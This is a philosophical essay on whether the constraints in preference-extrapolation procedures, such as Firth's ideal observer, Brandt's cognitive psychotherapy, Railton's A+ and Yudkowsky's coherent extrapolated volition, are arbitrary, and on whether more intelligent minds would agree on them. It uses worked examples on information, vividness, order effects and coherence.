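# Is the Choice of Constraints on Extrapolated Preferences Arbitrary, and Would More Intelligent Minds Agree on It?

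## What an extrapolation procedure is and what its constraints do

Many theories in ethics tie what is good for a person to what that person would want under better conditions, such as with more knowledge, clearer thinking or wider experience. Some proposals for advanced AI use the same idea to determine what a machine should do on people's behalf. Anyone who uses this idea has to choose which conditions count as better, and it is an open question whether that choice can rest on more than the chooser's own values.

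The idea is most plausible in small cases. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) describes a man called Ahmed who wants to catch the 7pm train. He believes he has to leave at 6 to make it, so he prefers leaving at 6 to 6.30, although he would otherwise like the extra time at home. In fact, 6.30 is early enough. A friend who wanted to help Ahmed would go by the preference he would have if he knew how long the trip takes.

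An extrapolation procedure generalises that move. It is a rule that takes an agent's present attitudes and returns the preferences the agent would have under stated improved conditions, called the agent's extrapolated or, equivalently, idealised preferences. A constraint is any condition that fixes how the procedure runs: what it adds, what may change, what must stay, the order of the steps, and when it stops. In Ahmed's case the constraints are obvious. The procedure adds one fact about travel time, leaves the rest alone, and stops. He wants the train and time at home both before and after, and the new fact only corrects his view of how to get them.

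Choosing constraints is harder once the procedure can change an agent's final goals, which are the things the agent wants for their own sake. Greaves and Lederman report that some theorists require idealised preferences to agree with the agent's actual fundamental values, while others let those values change, provided the new ones are what the agent would have after the right sort of idealisation. They themselves also require that "rational" not presuppose a view about what is objectively good for people, such as the view that a life spent counting blades of grass is worthless, because that view would then determine the result instead of the agent's preferences.

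The restriction is reasonable, but it removes the most obvious way of choosing between constraints, which is to see which ones lead to the right answer. A moral realist, who believes in moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, can judge the procedure by whether it finds those truths. Idealising subjectivists think something is valuable relative to an agent because the agent would value it after idealisation, so they have no independent truths about value to check the procedure's results against.

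### Four procedures and the constraints in them

Some readers find the idea already in David Hume and Adam Smith. The philosopher Jason Kawall judges that its best-known explicit defence is probably Roderick Firth's article "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). Firth proposed, roughly, that an act is right if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The constraints are the traits that describe this observer. A summary hosted by EPFL, the Swiss technical university, lists six: the observer knows every nonmoral fact, has unlimited powers of perception ("omnipercipience"), has no personal stake, is free of passion, is consistent, and is normal in all other respects. Firth left out knowledge of moral facts because an observer who already knew what was right could not be used to define it.

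Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), replaced the observer with a treatment he called "cognitive psychotherapy", which repeatedly confronts a person's desires with relevant, available information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Desires that survive count as rational. Brandt wanted to stay close to real psychology, so a desire is irrational only to the extent that the repeated exposure would actually weaken it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes this passage and objects that "would actually" doesn't help him, since what a desire would do under the treatment is still hypothetical. That objection seems too quick, because many claims about what would happen rest on good evidence. But Brandt's test has the odd consequence that a craving counts as rational if exposure to the facts would not weaken it.

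Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, separated the person who gives the advice from the person who gets it. Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's collected essays, quotes the thought experiment. An actual individual A is given unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full factual information, and becomes A+. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, not what he wants for himself, because their needs differ. Someone who knows every street in a city has no use for a map, but may well want his lost former self to have one. On the resulting account, as Zhuang (2025) states it in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, X is good for A if the fully rational and fully informed A would want the ordinary A to desire X.

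Firth, Brandt and Railton wanted to explain what "right", "rational" or "good for someone" amounts to, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) what goal to give an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. He begins with a case much like Ahmed's, in which Fred asks for box A because he wrongly thinks it contains a diamond. He then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred thinks a benevolent AI should have. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different possible future Freds would write different code, so somebody has to specify how the extrapolation runs.

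Yudkowsky's specification is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he offers as a starting point that may later replace itself. Under CEV, the AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. "Knew more" covers Fred's mistake about the boxes. "Thought faster" covers a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks but would prefer a simple one if he thought about it for another week. Yudkowsky says the phrase also covers thinking more intelligently.

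The third clause allows extrapolation to change a person's values. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An inspection of Fred's mind shows that his real motive is hatred, which he has rationalised. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to be free of it. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of what Fred wants in the extended sense. Under the fourth clause, the model should also include people's influence on one another, because nobody grows up alone.

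The remaining clauses deal with results. The AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and leaves options open where they diverge. Under the last two clauses, the procedure also works out which of their desires people wish to have counted, and how they wish the whole procedure to be interpreted or rewritten.

### The parts of a procedure

Any extrapolation procedure must specify seven things: which attitudes to start from, what information to add, which abilities to improve, which changes to forbid, what order to follow, when to stop, and how to interpret or combine the results.

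Firth's observer starts as a normal human being in general, Railton's A+ starts as the particular person A, and Yudkowsky's procedure starts with every human now alive. Infants complicate Yudkowsky's starting point, even though including everyone seems to leave the least to the designer. He points out that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, though its parents wish it to. An infant extrapolated purely from its own psychology may turn out nothing like a grown person. Yudkowsky would let the combined volition of humanity decide such cases, as well as whether chimpanzees get a say later.

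Information and abilities seem the least controversial settings, but the theories differ even on these. Brandt uses relevant and available information, while Railton uses full information. No human could hold full information in mind, so a designer who wants it must also increase the person's memory and intelligence, and the original person may find the result hard to recognise.

The rule on forbidden changes affects the outcome for Fred and Steve the most. If the procedure must preserve final goals, and Steve's death has become one of Fred's, Fred keeps his hatred. He loses it if his wish to be a better person may override his other wishes. A designer can defend either rule, because the hatred and the wish both belong to Fred, and the fact that one is about the other does not alone establish which should take priority.

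Reflection is path dependent when its result depends on the order of the steps as well as on their content. This happens when an early step affects how the agent responds to a later one. Yudkowsky's procedure settles whether Fred wants a given desire included before it settles what kind of AI Fred wants, and the reverse order might give a different answer.

Yudkowsky addresses when to stop extrapolating with a measure he calls distance. A short-distance extrapolation is one the person would readily accept once it was explained. A medium-distance one would seem obvious to them only after long education and argument, and a long-distance one is incomprehensible to them as they are now. He sets no single cut-off. Instead, an extrapolation's influence falls with distance, and it falls much faster for positive instructions than for warnings. For example, if our remote future selves would probably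 value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a fairly good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. (Later in the same essay he removes these rules about influence from the core proposal because they might make the starting procedure too hard to replace.) He also says that if the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should suspend work or shut down rather than guess.

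That leaves reading and combining. Railton's rule concerns reading, since it takes the advice of A+ and discards his personal wants. Procedures that cover many people must also combine their preferences. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, considers theories on which the idealised preferences of a community of advisers constitute the moral facts, and asks whether such advisers could still rank the options differently and what should follow if they did. Yudkowsky's rule considers how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak and confused one held by 60%.

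The designer can leave these choices to the agent only up to a point. As Yudkowsky explains in a reply to a correspondent, an agent cannot find out what "wiser" means by asking a wiser version of itself, because constructing that version requires a definition of "wiser". The designer can start with a rough definition, ask the improved agent for a better one, and repeat, but the first definition still has to come from somewhere. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers' choice of starting point will make a large difference. If the first procedure gives an unacceptable result, he would let them try others, up to three in all, which he equates with 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58). This figure understates their influence because it leaves out whatever led them to choose those three procedures over others.

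### Notation

E(a, C) denotes the preferences that agent a has after extrapolation under constraints C, where C covers all the procedure's settings, including which of a's attitudes count at the start. If chance events during extrapolation would change the result, E(a, C) is a range of preferences rather than a single ranking. Yudkowsky calls the width of that range "spread."

Convergence means that different procedures, or different minds, end in the same or nearly the same preferences. These two kinds of convergence are easy to confuse. Procedures with constraints C and C′ converge for an agent a if E(a, C) is close to E(a, C′). Agents a and b converge under the same constraints C if E(a, C) is close to E(b, C). Either kind can occur without the other. For example, Ahmed might reach the same preferences by every sensible procedure, while his neighbour reaches a different set by all of those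 procedures.

A procedure is self-ratifying if the agent would endorse it after going through it. Yudkowsky hopes that CEV will revise itself until it is self-ratifying. He thinks different satisfactory starting definitions may all lead to essentially one endpoint, or they may lead to several, each best by its own standard. Having several endpoints does not worry him as long as people end up in what he calls a Nice Place to Live. But whether a place is nice depends on the standard used to judge it, and that standard may differ between endpoints.

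### What "arbitrary" means, and the two claims

*Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (Tomasik, 2006) is an essay on whether to care about how beings feel or about whether they get what they want. In it, Tomasik observes that the idealisation procedure "is not unique" and that different versions may give significantly different results. He finds this troubling, but thinks it better to pick a plausible procedure than to give up on idealisation. Calling such a choice arbitrary can mean at least three things.

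"Arbitrary" can mean chosen without any reason. Hardly any serious constraint is arbitrary in this sense, though the random numbers in the AI's program would be if Yudkowsky set them by rolling thirteen dice, as he jokes he will.

A choice can also be arbitrary in the sense that the reasons all minds share do not settle it. This kind of arbitrariness can be harmless. Suppose a procedure has people reflect for fifty simulated years. Everyone might judge that fifty-one years would work equally well, in which case nobody has grounds to complain about either number.

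In the third meaning, which is the one mainly at issue, the choice has a justification, but only relative to the chooser's goals. For example, Yudkowsky chooses to start with a collective procedure rather than a separate extrapolation for each person, because a collective procedure can later vote to become an individual one and the reverse is impossible. This reason appeals to anyone who wants to keep options open. It need not appeal to a strict libertarian, who thinks it wrong to let a majority coerce anyone even for a while, and Yudkowsky grants that his design is a mistake if libertarianism is correct. Each side can explain its choice, but the explanation need not persuade the other side, because it rests on something that only one side cares about enough.

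The argument that constraints are arbitrary at bottom consists of two claims. The first is that no constraint is privileged, where a privileged constraint is one that every agent has reason to accept, whatever its goals. For any constraint C, some possible mind has goals that give it reason to prefer a different constraint C′. The second claim is that greater intelligence would not remove the disagreement. This resembles the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here has to mean skill at working out facts and finding effective means, because if it included caring about the right things, the second claim would be false by definition.

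This form of the argument is a reconstruction. Tomasik's remark is only that procedures differ in their results. He does not say that the choice between them depends on one's goals, or that smarter minds would go on disagreeing. Greaves and Lederman come closer to the claim about smarter minds. The economist John Harsanyi held that all people ultimately share the same "extended" preferences, which are preferences over whole situations, including whose life and tastes one has. One such situation is being Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating meat. Greaves and Lederman argue that Harsanyi's view is false if "fully informed and rational" has its usual, fairly minimal sense. But they discuss whether people agree about which lives are better, while the claim about smarter minds concerns whether all possible minds would agree about how to idealise.

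One claim can also be true without the other. Suppose minds with different goals now prefer different constraints only because some of them have made mistakes that a more capable reasoner would catch. Then the second claim is false, and the first may be too, since every mind might have had a reason to accept the same constraint without noticing it. A single privileged constraint would refute the first claim as stated, but could leave many questions about extrapolation unanswered. "Correct the agent's false beliefs about how to get what it wants" looks like a promising candidate, and it would be enough for Ahmed, but it would not settle what to do about Fred's hatred. How much either claim matters depends on how much E(a, C) changes when C changes. If every sensible set of constraints gave Fred roughly the same preferences, even permanent disagreement about the constraints would make little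 difference to him.

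## How much the result depends on the constraints

For some agents, the choice of constraints barely matters. One example is a robot that wants only to make paperclips and whose goal is stored in a separate part of its program. A designer could give the robot every fact and a far better mind without changing the goal, so the robot could be wrong only about how to achieve it.

Yudkowsky considers a similar separation in a comment on an article about CEV co-written by the LessWrong contributor crazy88. His example is someone who wants water but is about to drink a glass of bleach. If an AI could separate what this person values from what they believe, it could replace their beliefs with its own more accurate ones and work out that they should get water. He expects separating them to be hard because an accurate model of how a human decides would be very messy.

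People's goals, beliefs, habits and moods all affect one another, so a procedure meant only to inform someone may also change what they want. The change may depend on details that phrases like "full information" and "thinking clearly" don't specify.

### Full information

Theorists disagree about how much information to add, even though full information looks like the most neutral constraint because nobody wants to be mistaken. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that Bernard Williams required only that the agent have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required only completely accurate powers of imagination. Velleman (1988) reports in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that Brandt limited the information to the science of the person's own day, publicly accessible evidence and logic. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objects that a limit of this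 kind makes a person's good depend implausibly on when they live. Two patients with the same illness and the same wish to recover could get different answers about bloodletting because one was born before the relevant research.

Removing the limit causes a different problem. Sobel thinks the point of adding information is to give the agent what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of each option, including what it would feel like. But Sobel's earlier paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that it is hard to see how anyone could have such a forecast of all the lives open to them, and concludes that the whole approach is unworkable.

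Sobel's premises are that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can keep them from experiencing another as they otherwise would have. In his example, an advisor who has kissed many people can't find out what a first kiss would be like for someone who has never kissed anyone.

The advisor could forget each life before starting the next and get all the memories back at the end. According to crazy88's summary, Sobel replies that remembering a life alongside all the others may be very unlike living it, so the advisor may still misjudge it. The process might also drive the advisor mad. A designer could require the advisor to stay sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to the original person would stay sane through the process.

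Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that the idea of such an advisor makes sense. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, illustrates the problem by comparing two choices. Picking licorice ice cream over peach leaves a person's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity means choosing which capacities to develop. Normally, only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate each life. Norlin says that an advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that they would have no independent personality on which to base a preference.

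Norlin replies that Rosati shows such an advisor is hard to imagine but doesn't show it is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to full information, and that she might accept an account in which the person knows everything they are capable of knowing. This is a good defence of informed preferences in general, but it doesn't make the result depend less on the constraints, because what the person is capable of knowing depends on how much the designer improves their memory and imagination.

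Another reply is to ask less of the advisor. In *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument, gwern says much of the argument's force comes from assuming that the advisor must never make a mistake. Without that assumption, the advisor can be forgetful or ignorant to some degree. One commenter there compares a woman who spends her one day of life reading a good book with a man who spends his being beaten up by baboons. Ranking those two lives doesn't require a chameleon advisor. Another commenter suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend life A and others life B, then neither life is better, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

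That much vagueness is probably acceptable in a theory of well-being. But someone who has to bring about either A or B needs a further rule, and full information doesn't provide one.

### Vividness

Brandt's treatment requires people to represent the relevant facts to themselves vividly and repeatedly. Velleman objects that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that different representations may move a person differently.

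Suppose Denny has $10,000 and must decide whether to buy a grand piano or give the money to a malaria charity, where he expects it to save several lives. He knows all this and leans towards the piano. He may want to donate if he pictures one of the children he could save and her parents, but want to buy the piano if he pictures thirty years of evenings playing it. He may feel differently again if he thinks of the children as a fraction of everyone who will die of malaria that year. None of these pictures is false, and the instruction to be vivid doesn't specify how long he should spend on each.

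A defender could borrow Sobel's idea of a perfect forecast and choose the representation that best conveys what the option would be like. This would rule out some representations, such as one in which malaria resembles a mild cold. But this method works best when the option is an experience of Denny's own. Here he would have to represent what the outcome is like for several children, their families and himself, and representing each of them accurately doesn't determine how much attention each should get.

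Extra vividness can also conflict with other constraints. A man whose hand is trapped under a boulder will die unless he cuts it off. He would want to do it if he could think calmly, but the more vividly he imagines the knife, the less he may want to. Firth's observer, who is free of passion, would presumably tell him to cut, while Brandt's patient might not, even though both have the facts right.

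### Enhanced ability

Full information requires a larger mind, and one thought experiment imagines an extreme case. A man called Joe meets "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines that work like mirrors and compute something Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it's a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Joe could create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

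Joe would agree if he went through the same enhancement, but it's unclear why that should settle the matter for him now. He could instead consult a ghost of himself who has unlimited patience and can visit every place and time, but is hardly any cleverer than he is. The ghost has seen far more than Joe has and may still prefer the puppies. Both advisors are improved versions of Joe that differ mainly in how much ability the designer added.

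The same problem is easier to see with an ant. A designer could perhaps start from an ant and build a mind that knows everything, but few people would treat that mind's preferences as what the ant really wanted. Joe is much closer to the ghost than an ant is to a galactic brain. But there are many possible minds between the ghost and galaxy Joe, and "give him the abilities he needs" doesn't determine which one to stop at.

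Railton's version, in which galaxy Joe has to say what he wants ordinary Joe to want, may not avoid this. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) argues that an informed self can't want someone to have a desire that would be irrational for them. The person must be able to acquire the desire rationally, so what the advisor can reasonably recommend depends on what the advisor could reliably tell them. On this view, galaxy Joe can't simply order Joe to want the mirrors, and how much he can recommend depends on how long they are allowed to talk. Joe might understand only the appeal of the puppies after a week of explanation, and might need a century of lessons to understand the appeal of the mirrors.

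Sobel also worries that an advisor used to perfection might judge that the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as people may be horrified by the thought of living with severe brain damage. Yudkowsky suspects that the advisor would reach this judgment by seeing outcomes as gains or losses relative to its own position. People typically feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains, and experimenters can exploit this to produce circular preferences. A procedure that returns consistent preferences would have to replace these relative judgments with judgments of the outcomes themselves, and the advisor would then no longer see the ordinary person's life as a loss. That seems a plausible answer to Sobel's worry, but it makes the result depend on how the designer replaces the relative judgments.

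Some enhancements seem to change a person's goals. An advisor needs empathy, for example, to understand how it hurts people when a friend freely points out their faults. Norlin reports Rosati's objection that someone without empathy may not care what an empathetic advisor wants for her, just as a person who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary self craves it. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals can count as part of what motivates her. This helps if she wishes she were more empathetic. If she doesn't, the designer must decide whether her lack of empathy is a defect that prevents her from understanding the facts or part of the character that the procedure should preserve.

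### Legitimate influence

Most people would exclude brainwashing and blows to the head from an extrapolation procedure. Other influences are harder to classify. Suppose a novel with no false claims or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She could call the book propaganda now, but after reading it she would consider it a revelation, and no fact about the plot would show which description was right. Yet the procedure would return an egoist's preferences if it included the book and an altruist's if it did not.

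One plausible but imperfect test is whether the method would have worked with any message. If a speaker could have persuaded her of the opposite just as easily, she has some reason to distrust the result. But people's attachments to their hometown and family would fail this test, since they would have grown attached to a different town and family just as easily, and few would want a procedure to remove those attachments. The test also doesn't exclude the novel, because the novel works through what it says.

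A machine that produces bliss raises a similar difficulty. Its users come to think that time in the machine is the best thing in life, because it strongly stimulates the same reward system as travel, good food and love. Someone who now cares about other things would agree after trying it. They may have become addicted, or they may have learned how good such experiences are. The perfect forecast counts in favour of trying the machine, since nobody can know from a description what it feels like.

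In his comment on crazy88's article, Yudkowsky says that as an addict he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want a procedure to treat that future craving as a reason to give him heroin. He would rather it evaluate possible experiences by his current values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he might acquire later. This rule protects him from heroin and probably from the machine. Applied strictly, it would also have prevented any change of heart that began with an experience he didn't yet know how to value. A designer who relaxes the rule for music and friendship but keeps it for drugs is judging which new desires are improvements.

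### Coherence

Consistency seems a modest requirement. Suppose Francene prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she has a ticket to Los Angeles and will pay $10 for each swap to a city she prefers, she can pay to switch to San Francisco, then New York, then back to Los Angeles. She has then spent $30 and has the ticket she started with.

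Dropping any one of the three preferences removes the cycle:

- Without "Los Angeles over New York", her ranking is New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles.
- Without "New York over San Francisco", it is San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York.
- Without "San Francisco over Los Angeles", it is Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco.

Each ranking is consistent and keeps two of her original three preferences, but each puts a different city first. She could also declare all three cities equally good, which would stop the swaps but not settle where she should go.

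A more detailed rule can choose between the repairs. Suppose she would pay $50 to have New York instead of San Francisco, $40 to have San Francisco instead of Los Angeles, and only $10 to have Los Angeles instead of New York. If the rule drops her weakest preference, she goes to New York. Now suppose her preference for New York over San Francisco rests on one film she saw as a child. If the rule instead drops her least informed preference, she goes to San Francisco. Both rules are sensible, and both make her preferences consistent, so requiring consistency doesn't settle which to use.

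The same thing happens with moral views. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown in front of him to save an expensive suit. He also thinks he may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the cases. He has to give up one of these views. Hardly anyone in his position would decide that he may let the nearby child drown, so in practice reflection leaves him two options. He can conclude that he owes distant children far more than he thought, or that some difference between the cases matters after all. These conclusions could lead to very different lives.

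### Order

Even if the designer has fixed the list of experiences that the person will go through, their order may still matter. Let x be the weight the person gives to altruism as opposed to self-interest, from 0 to 1. They start at x = 0.5 and act altruistically if x ends up above 0.5. Experience A halves x, and experience B moves x halfway to 1, to (x + 1)/2.

- A then B: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625
- B then A: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375

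The person has the same two experiences in both cases but ends up an altruist in one and an egoist in the other. The starting value doesn't cause this gap, because for any x, A then B gives x/4 + 1/2, while B then A gives x/4 + 1/4, which is always 0.25 lower.

Repeating the experiences doesn't stop their order from affecting where a person ends up. After many rounds, x is close to 2/3 if B comes last and close to 1/3 if A does. The starting point soon stops mattering, because each round reduces the difference between any two people to a quarter of what it was. Two people with very different values would therefore converge if they followed the same order. For someone who starts at 0.5, averaging the results of the two orders gives exactly 0.5, which leaves them undecided.

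Some changes, though, give the same result in either order. If A subtracted 0.1 from x and B added 0.2, the result would be 0.6 whichever came first. Someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule also ends up with the same beliefs whatever order the evidence comes in. How path dependent real reflection is is an empirical question, and experiments on order effects provide some evidence.

Designers can sometimes cancel an order effect. Sobel describes a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream, in which the testers cleanse the palate between flavours and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. This works because the testers can separately measure how a flavour normally tastes to that person. With the egoist novel, there may be no separate fact about how much the reader "normally" values altruism.

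A related difficulty is that a person's outlook changes over the years, so extrapolating from her at twenty may give different advice from extrapolating from her at sixty. Sobel calls this the problem of "too many voices". The article that crazy88 co-wrote suggests a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate versions of the person that start at different ages and develop along different paths, and some of them would then vote and trade with one another. This gives a single answer, and it avoids the amnesia problem because no member has to live every life. But somebody has to choose the members and the voting rule. The article warns that if most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, a parliament picked at random could be made up of insane members.

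Even so, not every result is possible. In the example with A and B, every starting value leads to a final x between 0.25 and 0.75, so both orders rule out complete egoism and complete altruism. Real procedures may similarly agree on what they rule out. Hardly any plausible version of Denny would devote his life to eating bricks, even if the versions disagree about the piano. Someone who has to act could rely on what the versions share. How much they share depends partly on which procedures count as reasonable. If brainwashing counts, some version of Denny will eat bricks, and if the egoist novel counts, some version of the altruist will stop giving to charity.

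## Whether any constraints can be justified to every mind

A designer who wants to exclude brainwashing from an extrapolation procedure needs a reason. The reason might hold regardless of what anyone wants, or it might depend on what the agent wants now or would want after idealisation. A reason of the first kind would make the constraint privileged. Reasons based on the agent's own attitudes could come close to doing so if all agents' attitudes supported the same constraint.

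### Reasons that hold whatever anyone wants

Moral realists have an easy reason of this kind for making people calm and well informed, since such people are probably better at finding truths about value than drunk and ignorant people. In *Why idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch argues that idealising subjectivists can't use this reason and have nothing good to put in its place. His argument runs roughly as follows:

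1. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to charge their watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because a watch in good order is more likely to show the right time.
2. This reason assumes that the time is what it is regardless of the watch. If the reading itself made it noon, a slow watch would be just as correct, and nobody would have this reason to charge the battery.
3. Idealising subjectivists say that the agent's idealised reaction makes something valuable. It doesn't detect value that was already there.
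4. So they can't say that information or calm makes the reaction more accurate about value.
5. They need another reason to prefer the idealised reaction to the agent's present one, and the other reasons on offer don't fit their view.

Going by present desires isn't attractive either. Sobel, who defends idealisation against Enoch, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are too incompatible to be happy together. Enoch thinks subjectivists have a natural reason to go by her present desire, but that the results are hopeless. Idealising gives better results, but he thinks subjectivists have no reason to do it.

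Subjectivists might justify a constraint by its better results. Enoch replies that many different theories could give the same verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Appealing to results is also a problem if every mind must have reason to accept the constraint. A designer who picks constraints because she likes their results relies on her own view of which results are good, and a mind with other goals would like other results.

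David Lewis suggested that everyday practice supports idealisation. People who can't tell whether something would be good for them often try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their judgment more afterwards. Enoch thinks they do this because they implicitly believe in an independent answer that they might otherwise miss. But he grants that his argument doesn't refute subjectivists who say this belief is mistaken and offer idealisation as a replacement that keeps most of the practice. According to Sobel, many prominent subjectivists intended exactly that, so Enoch has conceded a lot. This defence works only for people who already have the practice and want to keep it, so it gives no reason to start to a mind that has never reasoned this way.

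Sobel's main reply is that idealisation does track an independent truth, namely what an option would be like. In his example, a woman wants a happy marriage to a man who exists only in her imagination. Sobel says a desire is more genuinely for its object if the person would still have it after picturing that object accurately. In his ice cream test, the testers can choose every precaution without knowing which flavour will win, and can even run the test double-blind, so they aren't arranging the result. He also doubts that subjectivists chose idealisation to get the answers they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can work out what a fully informed agent would want, and if so, it would be hard to rig a theory by appealing to one.

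This seems a good answer to the watch argument, because a procedure can be accurate about something even if it can't be accurate about value. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But even if Sobel is right, his answer supports fewer constraints than a procedure needs. Francene could know exactly what a week in each city would be like and still have circular preferences. The altruist could know exactly what her life would be like with and without the egoist novel and still not know which version of herself to consult.

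Some agents may not even have reason to accept the forecast. Suppose Tomas promised a dying friend to scatter her ashes on a mountain. He wants to keep the promise and doesn't care what the climb will feel like. An accurate forecast of the cold and exhaustion might make him lose his nerve. Sobel could reply that Tomas never really wanted this climb, but Tomas could equally say that the forecast frightened him out of something he did want. Sobel mainly discusses well-being, where what a life would be like obviously matters, but he thinks his argument extends to reasons for action. That extension is harder to accept for an agent whose goals have little to do with anyone's experience.

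Sobel mentions another possible defence, in the spirit of Hume. We use reason to find out what is true or false, and desires are neither, so reason has influenced a desire as much as it can once the desire is formed in light of all the facts. This would justify adding a great deal of information. But on the same Humean view, an agent can't work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake. If Giovanni can't decide from what he knows now whether to trust his intuition about the expensive suit or his principle about distant children, he may still be unable to decide after learning every remaining fact.

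Giovanni could borrow standards from subjects where people can check their answers. Suppose scientists prefer simple theories because simple theories have tended to make better predictions. He might then prefer the simplest moral view, which treats near and distant children alike. But an idealising subjectivist has no comparable record of simple moral views proving correct. Giovanni may still like simple principles, but then the constraint depends on his liking them.

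The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation in a subjectivist theory can be. He thinks that subjectivism itself requires idealising people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. His general point is useful even to someone who disagrees about which kind of idealisation is right. Correcting the woman's picture of her sweetheart differs from finding a ranking for Francene, who doesn't yet have one, and a good reason for doing one may be no reason for doing the other. But if subjectivism requires some kind of idealisation, that gives a reason only to people who accept subjectivism, and a mind that only wants paperclips needn't have any view about the nature of value.

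### Correcting mistakes about means

Correcting mistakes about means is a much better candidate for a privileged constraint than any other. In a case from Bernard Williams, a man who wants gin is about to drink a glass of petrol that he takes for gin. Anyone who wants gin has reason to want the glass that contains it, and an agent that wants diamonds, trains or paperclips likewise has reason to want whatever will actually get them. Such reasons depend on the agent having a goal, but hardly at all on which goal it is.

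A designer can test whether a constraint only corrects such mistakes by holding the agent's final goals fixed and checking whether the constraint changes only how the agent would pursue them. Correcting false beliefs about boxes and glasses passes this test, as does fixing arithmetic errors. Extra time to think passes if the agent spends it looking for an easier way to reach the banana.

Some apparent changes of heart pass too. Alfred takes his puppy to the park every day to make it happy. The puppy is actually a machine that feels nothing. Alfred would stop if he found out, but his goal of making an animal happy would not change.

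Most of the other constraints can't be justified to every mind as ways to help it get what it already wants. Calming the man trapped under the boulder changes how much his fear counts. Telling Denny to spend longer picturing the children changes how much their lives weigh against the piano. Giving someone more empathy may give her a new goal, and dropping one of Francene's preferences removes something she wanted. People may have other good reasons for all of these changes.

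Other cases are harder to classify. Sobel imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no desire for it. Pineapple is a means to something she already wants if she wants tasty food, but otherwise tasting it gives her a new desire. Sobel reports that the philosopher Donald Hubin avoids idealised desires by counting only what people now want for its own sake. On Hubin's view, if someone is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, that is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake.

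Hubin's view is simple and would keep the procedure close to correcting people's means to their ends. Enoch objects that Hubin still has to explain why these desires count and others don't. The view also requires a fact about what someone wants for its own sake before any idealisation, and such facts can be hard to find. Alfred may have wanted to make an animal happy, or he may have grown attached to this particular puppy, whatever it was made of. A designer could try to find out by imagining that Alfred learns the puppy is a machine and seeing whether he still goes to the park. But Alfred might keep going if a friend told him gently and stop if he saw the machine taken apart. The designer would then have to decide which way of learning the truth reveals Alfred's goal and which changes it.

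A few goals may conflict even with correcting an agent's means. Suppose a man wants above all to keep believing that his late wife was faithful, and would alter his own memory to protect the belief. He could probably accept a procedure that gives the facts to an idealised advisor and never tells him, but not if he also wants nobody, including the advisor, ever to use those facts. Such goals seem rare among people, but a privileged constraint has to suit every possible agent.

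### What the agent wants now

If the facts don't settle the remaining constraints, the designer could let the agent settle them. CEV does some of this when it extrapolates people towards "the people we wished we were". This is attractive because nobody imposes a stranger's standards on the agent. For example, if an agent trusts calm reflection more than strong feeling, the procedure can use calm reflection because she trusts it.

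But people are often as divided about how to decide as about what to do. Someone may think she should make important decisions alone, and also that she should make them only after arguing with her friends. Which she says she prefers may depend on whether she has just come from a quiet walk or a good argument. She could try to settle the conflict by reflecting further, but she doesn't know whether to do that alone or with friends.

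A committee choosing its own voting rule has the same difficulty. Suppose six of its ten members want majority rule and four want unanimity. If they decide by majority vote, they adopt majority rule, but if they require unanimity, neither proposal passes. Telling them to use the best voting rule doesn't help, because they disagree about which rule that is.

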